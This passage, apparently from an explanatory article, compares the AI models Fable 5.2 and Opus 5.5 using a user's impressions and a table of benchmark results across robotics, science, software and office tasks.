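These projects are not everyday work. For most purposes, Mowshowitz does not expect Fable 5.2 to be appreciably better than Opus 5.5, and he considers Opus 5.5 better at editing. He compares Fable to a bazooka, which is occasionally exactly what you need, and would use it for difficult, very complex or long tasks, the kind for which he might previously have tried Astra.

This is one heavy user's impression, and he doesn't count successes and failures, but Anthropic's own results show a similar pattern. The last column gives the gain as a share of the points Opus 5.5 missed, because a few points mean more when a score is near 100%.

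| Test | Type of work | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 | Share of missed points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo | Controlling a simulated robot | 39.4% | 64.9% | 42% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research | 58.7% | 74.6% | 38% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects | 21.3% | 41.3% | 25% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | Software engineering | 62.3% | 69.9% | 20% |
| OSWorld 2.1 | Operating a computer | 87.2% | 89.3% | 16% |
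| AutomationBench | Office applications | 42.5% | 51.4% | 15% |
| AA-Briefcase, written requirements | Office projects | 61.2% | 66.1% | 13% |

The gains are largest in robotics and science and smallest in office work, which fits the pattern in the Intelligence Index. Office work still improved, so a company with valuable office projects may find the extra accuracy worth paying for. The office tests also involve long tasks with many steps, so the evidence for a quick email or a meeting summary is limited to Mowshowitz's impression and Anthropic's advice to start with Opus 5.5. That advice is fairly credible because Anthropic is steering customers towards a cheaper model.

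Difficulty may not be the whole explanation. Fable 5.2 may trail Opus 5.5 slightly on AA-Briefcase because its work is less polished. Mollick's first Auden website was likewise accurate but poorly presented, though that is only one project. His video and keyboard games show that the model can also be inventive. A team that wants Fable's research to be more readable could have Opus 5.5 edit it, since Mowshowitz already uses that model for editing.
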